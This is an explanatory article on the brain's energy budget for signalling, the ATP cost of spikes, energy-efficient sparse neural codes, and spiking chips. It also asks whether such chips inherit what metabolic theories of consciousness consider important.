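# Brain energy budgets, efficient neural coding and spiking chips

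## The question and the basic terms

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuroscientists have drawn up energy budgets for the brain, itemised estimates of how much energy each process uses, and signalling accounts for a large part of the total. Many of them think this energy use favoured brains in which only a few neurons are active at any moment. Engineers build spiking chips, computer hardware whose artificial neurons also stay silent much of the time, and one of their main reasons is to save electricity.

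Brains fire sparsely, plausibly because spikes use a lot of energy, and some chips fire sparsely because their designers wanted to cut power use. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemistry by which a living thing draws energy from food and uses it to keep itself going. If they are right, it matters whether a chip with the brain's sparse pattern of firing has some of what makes metabolism important, or has only one of its effects.

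### The brain's share of the body's energy

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses roughly 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior*. That is about ten times the body's average per gram. In infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* Brain cells use glucose and oxygen from the blood to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule they break down for energy. Neurons use much of that energy to pump ions, which are electrically charged atoms, across the cell membrane.

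### Neurons, spikes and the ion pump

A typical neuron has branches that collect signals from other neurons and one long fibre, the axon, that carries its own signal away. Its membrane separates two salty fluids, with potassium ions plentiful inside the cell and sodium ions plentiful outside. At rest, the membrane lets potassium through about a hundred times as readily as sodium, so some potassium drifts out. Each ion carries a positive charge, so this loss leaves the inside slightly negative. That negative charge pulls potassium back, until the inward pull nearly balances the outward drift. The resulting voltage across the membrane is the membrane potential. Byrne's *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials* gives a resting value of −60 millivolts as an example, within a range from −40 to −80 depending on the type of neuron.

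Sodium tends to move in the opposite direction, into the neuron, because it is more concentrated outside and the negative interior attracts it. A little leaks in all the time, and more enters at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical, called a transmitter, that opens channels in the receiving neuron's membrane. If the synapse is excitatory, sodium flows in and the membrane potential rises towards zero. Inhibitory synapses make the receiving neuron less likely to fire.

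When the membrane potential climbs to a threshold, around −45 millivolts in one of Byrne's examples, the membrane suddenly becomes far more permeable to sodium. Sodium rushes in and briefly makes the inside of the cell positive. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage back down. This event, called an action potential or spike, lasts about a millisecond. Spikes are all-or-none, meaning an input that barely reaches the threshold produces a spike of the same size as an input that goes well past it. Byrne compares this to a fuse, which burns no hotter when lit with a hotter match and carries the flame to its far end without fading. A stronger stimulus therefore produces more spikes. The number of spikes a neuron produces per second is its firing rate.

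Ions cross the membrane during a spike without using ATP, because the concentration differences and the voltage together drive them across. The neuron then needs ATP to move the sodium back out, or the concentration difference that drives the next spike would gradually disappear. A protein in the membrane, the sodium–potassium pump, moves the sodium out against both the concentration difference and the voltage. For each molecule of ATP it breaks down, it moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. If 300 million sodium ions enter a neuron, removing them takes 100 million molecules of ATP.

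This fixed ratio is what makes an energy budget possible. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, use it to convert measured flows of ions into amounts of ATP, and they note that most of the energy the brain uses for signalling goes on pumping sodium out. A silent neuron has costs too, because of the sodium that seeps in at rest. But each extra spike lets in sodium along the axon, and then more sodium enters the receiving neurons at the excitatory synapses that the spike activates. (How the total divides among these processes is a matter for the itemised budgets.)

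The brain's limited energy supply may have shaped how it represents information. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) argued in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* that, because signalling uses a large fraction of the brain's energy, the need to save energy favours efficient codes and efficient wiring, with only a minority of neurons active at once. A sparse code is one in which only a small fraction of neurons is active at any moment. An energy-efficient code is one that carries the most information per unit of energy. It need not be the sparsest code available, because a brain that never fired would save energy but convey no information.

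In neuroscience, an energy constraint is a limit on energy use, or a penalty for it, that affects which designs or states a system can have. Attwell and Laughlin infer what kind of neural code to expect from how much energy signaling uses. This doesn't establish that energy use shaped brains, since a code could be sparse for other reasons and save energy as a by-product.

### A spiking unit, step by step

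The units of an ordinary artificial neural network send each other numbers that can take many values, such as 0.37 or 2.1. In a spiking neural network, each unit adds up its input over time and outputs a 1, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. At all other time steps it outputs 0.

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its justification, as Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* presents it, starts from the all-or-none character of real spikes. If all the spikes of a neuron have roughly the same shape, the shape cannot carry information, and a modeller can replace each spike with a bare event at a moment in time. What remains to describe is how the membrane potential, *u*, moves between spikes:

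τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

The first term on the right is the leak. It draws the potential back towards its resting value, *u*_rest, because charge escapes through the membrane. The second term is the input current *I* multiplied by the membrane's resistance *R*. The time constant τ sets how fast the leak works, and for a typical neuron it is around 10 milliseconds, about ten times as long as a spike. When *u* reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets *u* to a lower value.

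Digital hardware applies the equation in discrete time steps. At each step, it multiplies the old potential by a fixed leak factor, adds the new input and compares the result with the threshold. *Neuromorphic Imaging Flow Cytometry combined with Adaptive Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with a leak factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 1. After a spike, the unit subtracts the threshold from its potential. If τ is 10 milliseconds, a leak factor of 0.8 corresponds to a step of a little over 2 milliseconds.

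Suppose a unit with these settings has two input synapses, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.3. The weight is the amount one arriving spike adds to the unit's potential. The potential starts at zero, and the unit receives a spike from A at step 1, none at step 2, one from A at step 3 and one from B at step 4.

| Step | Spike arriving from | Left after leak | Added | Potential | Output | Carried forward |
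|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | none | 0.480 | 0 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.480 |
| 3 | A | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.984 | 0 | 0.984 |
| 4 | B | 0.787 | 0.3 | 1.087 | 1 | 0.087 |

At step 3 the potential falls just short of the threshold. Without the leak, the two spikes from A would have added up to 1.2 and the unit would have fired. At step 4 input through the weaker synapse makes it fire, but only because the second spike from A came one step earlier. The unit responds more to inputs that arrive close together than to inputs that are far apart, as real neurons do to a first approximation. Some versions reset the potential to a fixed value after a spike; a reset to zero here would discard the leftover 0.087.

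Nothing in the unit's leak and reset arithmetic corresponds to the pump that maintains the ion differences behind a living neuron's resting potential. That pump uses ATP whether or not the cell fires. Neuronal Dynamics derives the equation from a circuit in which a battery represents the resting potential, and openly says that the battery was put in "by hand". In the table, the battery is replaced by zero, the value towards which the potential decays. Running the unit takes electricity, but the amount depends on the hardware and does not appear in the equation.

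### Spiking chips

A spiking chip is hardware built to run spiking neural networks, and it usually does work only when a spike arrives. In the example, no spike arrives at step 2, so such a chip has no weight to fetch from memory and nothing to add. When a spike arrives, its value is 1, so the chip can add the weight without multiplying. In principle, the chip therefore uses little energy when neurons are silent, which gives designers a reason to favor sparse firing that looks much like the one Attwell and Laughlin describe for brains.

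Spiking chips are one kind of neuromorphic hardware, which borrows features of nervous systems. *Spiking Neural Networks for Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron as the most common model in such hardware. Other neuromorphic designs rely on analogue circuits, which compute with continuously varying voltages or currents.

The term "firing rate" has different meanings in the two fields. For a biological neuron, it is the number of spikes per second. For a chip, it is the fraction of neurons that spike per time step, which engineers also call the spike rate. Comparing the two requires knowing the length of the time step. Quanta Magazine puts the average for neurons in the brain at 4 spikes per second. That same activity would mean 0.4% of neurons spiking per step with 1-millisecond steps, and about 4% with 10-millisecond steps.

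### Functionalism and the metabolic alternative

Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts it as a working definition, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

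Functionalism is the view that the right organisation is enough for a mind, whatever the material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a state is a pain because of the role it plays. Injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. On this view, a silicon state that played the same role would also be a pain.

A metabolic view is any view on which consciousness requires metabolism or something that depends on it. On such a view, a machine could match the brain's computations and still lack experience because it lacked metabolism or what depends on it. Seth's position is close to this. He argues that only living systems are conscious, though he does not think all of them are, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based.

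The two camps overlap. A functionalist may hold that the organisation that matters includes how an organism regulates and sustains itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) allows for this by treating biological naturalism, the family of views that includes Seth's, as a kind of functionalism about organisms, because some other material might in principle have the same causal powers. The two camps still disagree about which features of a brain have to be present, and the brain's sparing use of spikes is one candidate.

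### Inheritance or symptom

Suppose some metabolic view is true and a chip has the brain's efficient code. The inheritance claim is that, by having this code, the chip also has what matters on that view. The symptom claim is that the code is only an effect of the energy constraint, and that the chip lacks what matters.

The inheritance claim treats the efficient code like an artificial heart valve, which does a valve's job even though it is made of carbon or steel. The symptom claim treats it like a thermometer reading of 39 degrees, which can indicate a fever in a person but not when the thermometer is on a radiator.

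A functionalist who thinks that the right computations suffice needs neither claim. For the functionalist, the chip's prospects depend on which computations it runs, and its power consumption matters only if saving energy changes them. Both claims also require that energy helped to shape the brain's code. If it did not, a sparse chip resembles the brain for some unrelated reason, and the chip has nothing to inherit and no symptom to show.

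Even granting all of that, the answer depends on which metabolic view is meant. The neuroscientist Borjan Milinkovic, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), holds that energy limits shape what brains can represent and how they learn, and that a new kind of machine might qualify if energy shaped its computing in a comparable way. An efficient code would be relevant on this view, though Milinkovic requires much more. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sets a stricter condition: a candidate for consciousness must build and repair itself through its own metabolism. A chip built in a factory and maintained by people fails that condition, no matter how rarely its neurons fire.

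## What a spike costs in ATP

Attwell and Laughlin estimated how much ATP a spike uses in rodents by counting the ions that cross a neuron's membrane, converting that count to ATP, and checking the total for a gram of brain against what a living brain uses. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled their figures up to human neurons and estimated how many spikes the measured energy supply of human cortex could support.

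### From membrane area to ATP

A cell membrane is a thin insulating layer between two conducting fluids, so it stores charge as a capacitor does. To shift the voltage across it, a certain amount of charge has to cross for every unit of area, and in a spike sodium ions carry that charge. The minimum is:

charge = membrane area × capacitance per unit area × change in voltage

Attwell and Laughlin calculated how many sodium ions have to enter an average neuron in rodent cortex to produce a spike. The neuron's axon, including all its branches, runs for about 4 centimetres through the grey matter and is 0.3 micrometres thick, which gives it roughly 0.04 square millimetres of membrane. With a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, changing the voltage across that membrane by 100 millivolts takes 3.77 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs. Each sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so about 236 million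 ions have to enter the axon. The cell body and the dendrites, the branches that collect input, need about 52 million more.

These 288 million sodium ions are the minimum needed for one spike. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied that figure by four, based on old measurements in squid, to get 1.15 billion. At three sodium ions per ATP, sending one spike through the cell uses 384 million ATP molecules, more than four-fifths of them for the axon.

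The spike then triggers activity at synapses. Most excitatory synapses use the transmitter glutamate, which the axon releases in packets of about 4,000 molecules called vesicles. The glutamate from one vesicle lets about 410,000 sodium ions into the receiving neuron, and pumping them out takes about 137,000 ATP. Smaller uses, mainly removing the calcium that triggers release and recycling the glutamate, bring the total to 164,000 ATP per vesicle. A spike reaches about 8,000 release sites, but only a quarter of them release a vesicle, so the spike releases 2,000 vesicles, which take 328 million ATP. Much of this is used in other neurons, but Attwell and Laughlin attribute it to the neuron that fired. Including the ATP used for the spike itself, their total is about 710 million ATP per spike.

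A silent neuron uses 342 million ATP per second to maintain its resting potential, and its accompanying glial cell (a support cell) uses another 102 million. Attwell and Laughlin assumed a firing rate of 4 spikes per second, the upper end of the averages other researchers had recorded in freely moving rats. At that rate, spikes account for 47% of the signalling energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons for 34%, and resting potentials for 13%.

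The total is 3.29 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second. A gram of cortex has 92 million neurons, so it uses 30 micromoles of ATP per minute (a micromole is about 6 × 10¹⁷ molecules). Attwell and Laughlin compare this rate to that of human leg muscle during a marathon.

Attwell and Laughlin acknowledged that some of their inputs were uncertain. Published values for the conductance of cortical synapses differed by more than a factor of ten, so they relied on better measurements from other parts of the brain. Experimenters also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which would make the assumed average rate of 4 spikes per second too high. And a spike may fail to enter some branches of its axon, in which case it uses less ATP than they assumed.

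### Why the spike got cheaper

The factor of four, which was later revised, came from the squid giant axon, where potassium starts to leave while sodium is still coming in. A sodium ion entering and a potassium ion leaving cancel electrically, so they don't change the voltage, but the pump still has to move both back. The more the two flows overlap, the more sodium a spike needs. The sodium entry ratio is the amount of sodium that enters divided by the theoretical minimum, and in the squid it was about 4.

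Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, measured the ratio in a thin axon of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They recorded the shape of a spike in the axon, then removed a small patch of membrane, applied the same voltage change to it and measured the currents, according to The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy*. Sodium had almost stopped flowing before potassium started to flow, and the ratio was only 1.3. Carter and Bean (2009), in *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*, found about 25% excess sodium entry in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in mice at body temperature.

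Warmth is part of the explanation. Yu (2012), in *Temperature-fastened sodium inactivation accounts for energy efficient cortical action potentials*, used experiments and computer models and found that sodium channels close faster at higher temperatures, which reduces the overlap and brings the ratio close to 1. But warmth can't be the whole explanation, because Carter and Bean also measured a ratio of about 2 in Purkinje cells, large, fast-firing neurons in the cerebellum that are just as warm.

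Howarth and colleagues redid Attwell and Laughlin's calculation with a ratio of 1.24 and changed nothing else. They also applied the new ratios to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The table gives the resulting shares of signalling energy.

| Use of signalling energy | Cerebral cortex, Attwell and Laughlin | Cerebral cortex, Howarth and colleagues | Cerebellar cortex, Howarth and colleagues |
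|---|---|---|---|
| Postsynaptic receptors | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Calcium entry and vesicle cycling | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Transmitter recycling | 3% | 4% | 3% |

In the cerebral cortex, the estimated share of ATP used by postsynaptic receptors rose from 34% to 50%, although the estimate of synapses' ATP use did not rise. The estimate for spikes fell, which reduced the total and made every other share larger.

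*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a figure from the revised budget of about 119 million ATP for sending a spike through the cell. The synapses use another 328 million, unchanged from the 2001 budget, which brings the total to about 447 million. This is almost the same as the 444 million that a neuron and its glial cell use in one second without spiking. In the 2001 budget, a spike used as much ATP as 1.6 seconds without spiking. The revised numbers therefore somewhat weaken the argument for sparse codes based on a spike's energy use, though at 4 spikes per second, spikes and their effects still use about 80% of signalling energy.

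These figures are for an average cell, and real cells vary a lot. In *State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost*, Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues studied how the efficiency of a spike varies with membrane voltage and location within a rat pyramidal cell. They reconstructed a large cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and the BioNumbers database lists their estimate for it as 480 to 800 million ATP per spike. That is four to seven times the revised average, and higher than the 384 million that Attwell and Laughlin got with the squid ratio.

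### Does the total match what brains use?

Brain cells also use energy to stay alive: they replace proteins and lipids, carry material along their axons and rebuild the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside the cell. Neuroscientists call this housekeeping, and a budget for signalling leaves it out. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that it uses about 10 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, because blocking the sodium–potassium pump or inducing coma roughly halves the whole brain's energy use and leaves about that much. Adding the 30 for signalling gave a total of 40, which seemed to fit the range of 33 to 50 measured in the grey matter of rats.

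The predicted total fits the measurements less well with the lower estimate of energy per spike. Howarth and colleagues got only 20.4 for signalling. They assumed that housekeeping takes a quarter of the total, as in the 2001 budget, and arrived at 27.2, below the measured range. But lower energy use per spike is no reason to think housekeeping uses less too, and holding it at a quarter cuts it from 10 to 6.8. Keeping the 10 would give 30.4, which is closer but still too low. If housekeeping takes half of the total, as some whole-brain studies suggest, the prediction rises to 40.7, well inside the range.

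Howarth and colleagues think uncertainty about housekeeping energy use is the most likely reason for the shortfall. That's plausible, but this uncertainty also makes the total a rather weak test of the budget. In 2001 the same comparison showed good agreement even though the estimate of the energy used to propagate spikes was more than three times too high.

Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, directly measured the energy used for housekeeping. They took live slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats, blocked one process at a time with a drug, and measured the drop in oxygen use with an electrode. Blocking the turnover of actin cut oxygen use by 25%, and blocking the turnover of microtubules, which like actin are part of the cytoskeleton, cut it by 22%. Blocking lipid and protein synthesis together cut it by 18%, nearly all due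 to lipids, since blocking protein synthesis alone had no detectable effect.

Blocking the pump halved oxygen use, but only when the researchers left calcium out of the bath. The contributions add up to 115%, so at least some of them must be too high. The slices also had so little spontaneous signalling that its oxygen use was undetectable, which makes housekeeping's share look larger than it would in a working brain. They came from ten-day-old brains, which are still growing. The experiment is better evidence that the cytoskeleton uses a large share of the energy, which earlier modelling had put at under 1%, than it is for any exact percentage in adults.

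Engl and colleagues cite a non-signalling share of about 45% for the intact brain. Scientific American reported a study by Wei Chen, a radiologist at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues that put it at a third. With a 45% share, Howarth's 20.4 for signalling implies a total of about 37, well within the measured range. The total falls to about 31 if the share is a third, which is below that range.

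Mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP, provide another check, since they should be most common where cells use most energy. In visual cortex, 62% of them are in dendrites, 36% in axons and their terminals, and 2% in glia. Attwell and Laughlin predicted energy shares of 53%, 42% and 5%. Redoing their sum with the lower energy estimate for a spike gives about 70%, 23% and 8%, which is a worse match for axons. Neither Attwell and Laughlin nor Howarth and colleagues did this calculation. Perhaps axons use energy for something that the budget undercounts, although mitochondria are only a rough guide to energy use.

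*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, agrees that the older budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but suggests that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles. Its evidence is that axon terminals retrieve used vesicles much less effectively when experimenters block ATP production. This shows that retrieval needs ATP, but not how much, since a process that uses little ATP can also fail when ATP runs out. Attwell and Laughlin allotted about 800 of the 164,000 ATP per vesicle to release and retrieval together. Even if these steps used ten times as much, the total per vesicle would rise by less than 5%.

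Both budgets also treat every neuron as excitatory, which probably introduces only a small error. About 90% of cortical synapses release glutamate, and Attwell and Laughlin calculated that their total would fall by only 3% if inhibitory synapses used no energy on the receiving side. Howarth and colleagues estimated that restoring chloride, the ion that flows at many inhibitory synapses, takes under 1% of the energy needed to reverse an equivalent change in sodium. Published figures can differ by much more than this. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a review of energy use at inhibitory synapses, attributes 80% of the brain's energy to synapses. In the revised cortical budget, synapses use 59% of the signalling energy, and the share reaches 80% only if spikes are included.

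### A different budget in the cerebellum

Maintaining resting potentials takes 54% of signalling energy in the cerebellar cortex, against 20% in the cerebral cortex, mostly because the cerebellar cortex has enormous numbers of granule cells. Each of these tiny neurons has only about four excitatory inputs but about 4.5 millimetres of thin axon to keep charged. Howarth and colleagues estimate that a granule cell uses 71% of its signalling energy to maintain its resting potential.

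Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. In the budget, each fires around 50 spikes per second and has about 26,000 active inputs. Spikes use 52% of its signalling energy, postsynaptic receptors 38%, and the resting potential 9%. A Purkinje cell uses 8.19 billion ATP molecules per second, 62 times as much as a granule cell. But granule cells outnumber Purkinje cells 274 to 1, so they account for 67% of the total signalling energy and Purkinje cells for only 15%. If every Purkinje cell doubled its firing rate to 100 spikes per second, total signalling energy would rise by only 8%.

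So a high firing rate doesn't have to use much of the tissue's energy, if few cells fire that fast. In a population like the granule cells, where most of the energy goes to maintaining the neurons whether or not they fire, keeping them quiet saves proportionately less.

The cerebellar budget is also less certain than the cortical one. It estimates that signalling uses 12.8 micromoles per gram per minute, while the measured total for signalling and housekeeping together is 20.5. Howarth and colleagues assign the whole difference to housekeeping. The sodium entry ratio they use for granule cells, 1.04, comes from a computer model that other researchers had adapted from a turtle neuron. Raising it to 1.6 changes little, because granule cells use so little energy on spikes. The electrical properties of the granule cell's axon matter far more. If its membrane leaked as much per unit of area as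 the membrane of the cell body, the predicted total would be 44.9, more than twice the measured value. Howarth and colleagues therefore reject that assumption.

### How many spikes can human cortex afford?

A budget built up from ion movements can come out too high or too low and need adjusting, so Lennie fixed the total in advance. Brain scans show that human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, the entire cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.

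About half of the cortex's ATP, 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules per minute, powers the sodium–potassium pump. The other half goes to housekeeping and other work unrelated to signalling. The pump uses 1.3 × 10²¹ of its share to maintain the resting potentials of neurons and glia, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute for spikes, about an eighth of the cortex's total.

Lennie then needed the cost of a human spike. The average neuron in human cortex has about 10 centimetres of axon in the grey matter, 2.5 times as much as in rodents, and makes about 17,500 synapses. Scaling up Attwell and Laughlin's figures accordingly gives 2.4 billion ATP per spike, 3.3 times the cost in a rat. About half of this goes on currents in the receiving neurons and a third on the axon. The pump's part is 2.2 billion. Dividing the available energy among 19 billion neurons gives:

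3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 60 seconds × 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

This is about one spike every six seconds, but neurons don't all fire at the same rate. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, the supply can support a strong signal in about 1 neuron in 312 at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

Lennie's calculation used the squid ratio because it predates the measurements in mammals. Of the 2.4 billion ATP per spike, 920 million were for propagation. Replacing the squid ratio of 4 with the mammalian ratio of 1.24 reduces this to about 285 million and raises the average rate that the energy budget can support to about 0.23 spikes per second, or 0.22 with different rounding. About 1 neuron in 220 could then be strongly active. This recalculation is not from Lennie or Howarth and colleagues. The rate rises by less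 than half, even though propagation uses over two-thirds less ATP, because synaptic currents use more ATP than propagation does.

Other assumptions matter more. Except for the recalculated row, the figures below are Lennie's.

| Assumption | Affordable spikes per second per neuron |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.16 |
| Sodium entry ratio of 1.24 instead of 4 (recalculated) | about 0.23 |
| Synapses fail 20% of the time instead of 50% | 0.12 |
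| Synapses fail 80% of the time | 0.24 |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker, in the same volume | 0.26 |
| Pump uses 40% of cortical energy instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| Pump uses 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use of 0.60 instead of 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Several assumptions that favour a high rate, together | 0.94 |

The last row is Lennie's upper estimate, which assumes unreliable synapses, thicker fibres, some insulated axons, higher glucose use and a larger share for the pump. Even then, only about 1 neuron in 53 could fire at 50 spikes per second. Using the lower ATP figure per spike would raise this fraction somewhat further.

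The energy left for spikes is the small difference between the pump's total energy use and the part that maintains resting potentials, so the estimated spike rate is sensitive to the pump's share. Resting potentials use 1.3 of the pump's 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. If they used about 30% more than Lennie assumed, nothing would be left for spikes. Lennie regards this estimate as one of the less certain inputs and notes that it may be too low. The figure of 0.16 spikes per second is therefore best read as "well under one", since the conclusion that average rates must be low is more reliable than the exact number.

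On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the 4 spikes per second that Attwell and Laughlin used for rats and that Quanta Magazine gives for the brain in general. One likely reason for the conflict is that electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones, so recordings make the average look too high.

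Lennie also looked at what happens when the cortex works harder. Glucose use in visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering display. If the neurons were silent in the dark, the extra energy would pay for 0.80 spikes per second per neuron, or 1 neuron in 63 firing at 50 per second. If they had been averaging 3 spikes per second already, the figure would be 1 in 25. So even in strongly driven visual cortex, probably no more than a few percent of neurons are strongly active at once. (Whether so small a fraction is also the most efficient one is a question about codes.)

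Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. If a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, and a human neuron gets about the same energy, then human neurons must fire less often, which would support Lennie. But Herculano-Houzel presents the result as evidence against the common assumption that neurons in larger brains each use more energy, and Lennie's scaling from rats to humans assumes that human neurons are larger and use more energy. Total energy use per neuron can't show whether a human spike uses more energy than a rat's, because a few spikes that each use a lot of energy can add up to the same total as many that each use little.

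### Communication and computation

All of these budgets divide energy use by physical process. Levy and Calvert (2021) instead divide it by function in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They count spikes travelling along axons and the release of transmitter as communication. They define computation as what the receiving neuron does with its inputs to determine whether it fires. They estimate that computation in the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts.

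That is surprising because in Howarth and colleagues' budget, postsynaptic receptors, on the receiving side of the synapse, use half of the signalling energy. Part of the difference is probably that the rodent budgets cover only grey matter and leave out the long axons that connect distant regions, whereas Levy and Calvert include long-distance communication. But a gap this wide must also reflect different estimates of how much synaptic current flows, so reclassifying the older budget's figures would not be enough to produce Levy and Calvert's ratio of 35.

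The split between computation and communication also depends heavily on how the two are defined. Using a narrower, microscopic definition of computation, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) counted some of the signalling inside a single neuron as communication and attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication. That leaves 0.002% for computation, compared with nearly 3% of the two combined in the 2021 estimate, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Under either definition, communication uses most of the energy, so a brain can save more by sending fewer spikes over shorter distances than by making each neuron's computation more efficient.

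## Which codes and which wiring save energy

A brain can save energy by sending fewer spikes or by sending them over shorter distances. But a neuron that rarely fires conveys little information, and a network with only short connections needs many relays to carry a signal from one side to the other.

### Four descriptions of a thrifty code

A code is sparse when few neurons are active at any one moment, which is different from having a low firing rate averaged over the whole population and over time. If 5% of the neurons in a region fire at 100 spikes per second and the rest stay silent, the code is sparse, but the average is 5 spikes per second, which is more than Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rats. If every neuron fires once every ten seconds, all at the same instant, the average is only 0.1 spikes per second, but the code is not sparse, because every neuron is active whenever it conveys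 anything.

In a low-redundancy code, neurons don't repeat information that other spikes already carry. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory systems recode their input to remove such repetition. Neuroscientists call this the efficient coding hypothesis, but the efficiency it refers to is not about energy. As Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, points out, removing redundancy maximises bits per second, while an energy-efficient code maximises bits per joule. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

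A hundred neurons that each fire independently in half of the time steps carry 100 bits per step. No code for a hundred on-off units can carry more, so this one has no redundancy, even though half of its neurons are active on average. A sparse code can be highly redundant, for example if its neurons fire in identical groups of ten. Barlow also thought the cortex represents things with very few active neurons, but Lennie notes that Barlow's reasons were quite different from the energy argument.

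A code's energy efficiency depends on how much energy a spike uses compared with silence. The other three descriptions don't include this comparison.

### How rare spikes should be

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, argued that judging a neural code's efficiency should include how much more energy a neuron needs to recover from a spike than to stay inactive. When that energy is counted, the codes that can represent the most are generally not the most efficient.

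Suppose that a neuron either fires or stays silent in each time step. A silent step uses 1 unit of energy, a step with a spike uses *r* units, and *p* is the chance of a spike. The average energy per step is then 1 + (*r* − 1)*p*. If the steps are independent and there is no noise, the average information per step is the binary entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half. It falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1, because a neuron that always does the same thing conveys nothing. The energy-efficient code is the one that maximises information divided by energy:

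*H*(*p*) / (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*)

At the maximum, a small change in *p* changes the top and the bottom of this fraction in the same proportion:

log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) · (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*) = (*r* − 1) · *H*(*p*)

Writing out *H*(*p*) and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves log₂ *p* = *r* log₂(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* = (1 − *p*)^*r*. If *x* = 1 − *p* is the chance of silence, then:

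*x* + *x*^*r* = 1

So a spike should be exactly as unlikely as *r* silent steps in a row. Less likely events carry more information, and at this probability a spike carries *r* times as much information as a silent step. It also uses *r* times as much energy, so the two give the same number of bits per unit of energy. If spikes gave more than silence, the neuron could improve its code by firing more often, and if they gave less, it could improve its code by firing less often.

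When *r* is 1, *x* is one half. When *r* is 10, *x* is about 0.835, because 0.835 to the tenth power is about 0.165. When *r* is 100, *x* is about 0.967.

| Energy of a spike relative to silence (*r*) | Best chance of a spike | Bits per step | Energy per step | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.05 |

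Spikes are rare in the last row, but they still account for more than three-quarters of the energy.

The next table applies the same formula to 100 neurons with *r* = 100. Some of its codes are low in redundancy, some are sparse, and one is both sparse and efficient.

| Code | Bits per step | Energy per step | Bits per 100 units of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron fires independently in 50% of steps | 100 | 5,050 | 2.0 |
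| Each neuron fires independently in 3.3% of steps | 21 | 431 | 4.9 |
| Each neuron fires independently in 0.1% of steps | 1.1 | 110 | 1.0 |
| Ten groups of ten identical neurons, each group firing in 3.3% of steps | 2.1 | 431 | 0.5 |
| All neurons fire together in 3.3% of steps | 0.2 | 431 | 0.05 |

Three of these codes have the same average firing rate and use the same energy, but the best of them carries a hundred times as much information as the worst. The sparsest code uses the least energy, but it carries only about a fifth as much information per unit of energy as the most efficient code.

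Lennie applied Levy and Baxter's analysis to human cortex. A strong signal of 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds uses more than 100 times the energy a neuron needs to maintain its resting potential over that time, so the most energy-efficient fraction of active neurons is about 3%. A similar model by Attwell and Laughlin gives 1% to 4% for a group of neurons that can represent between 100 and 1,000 different things.

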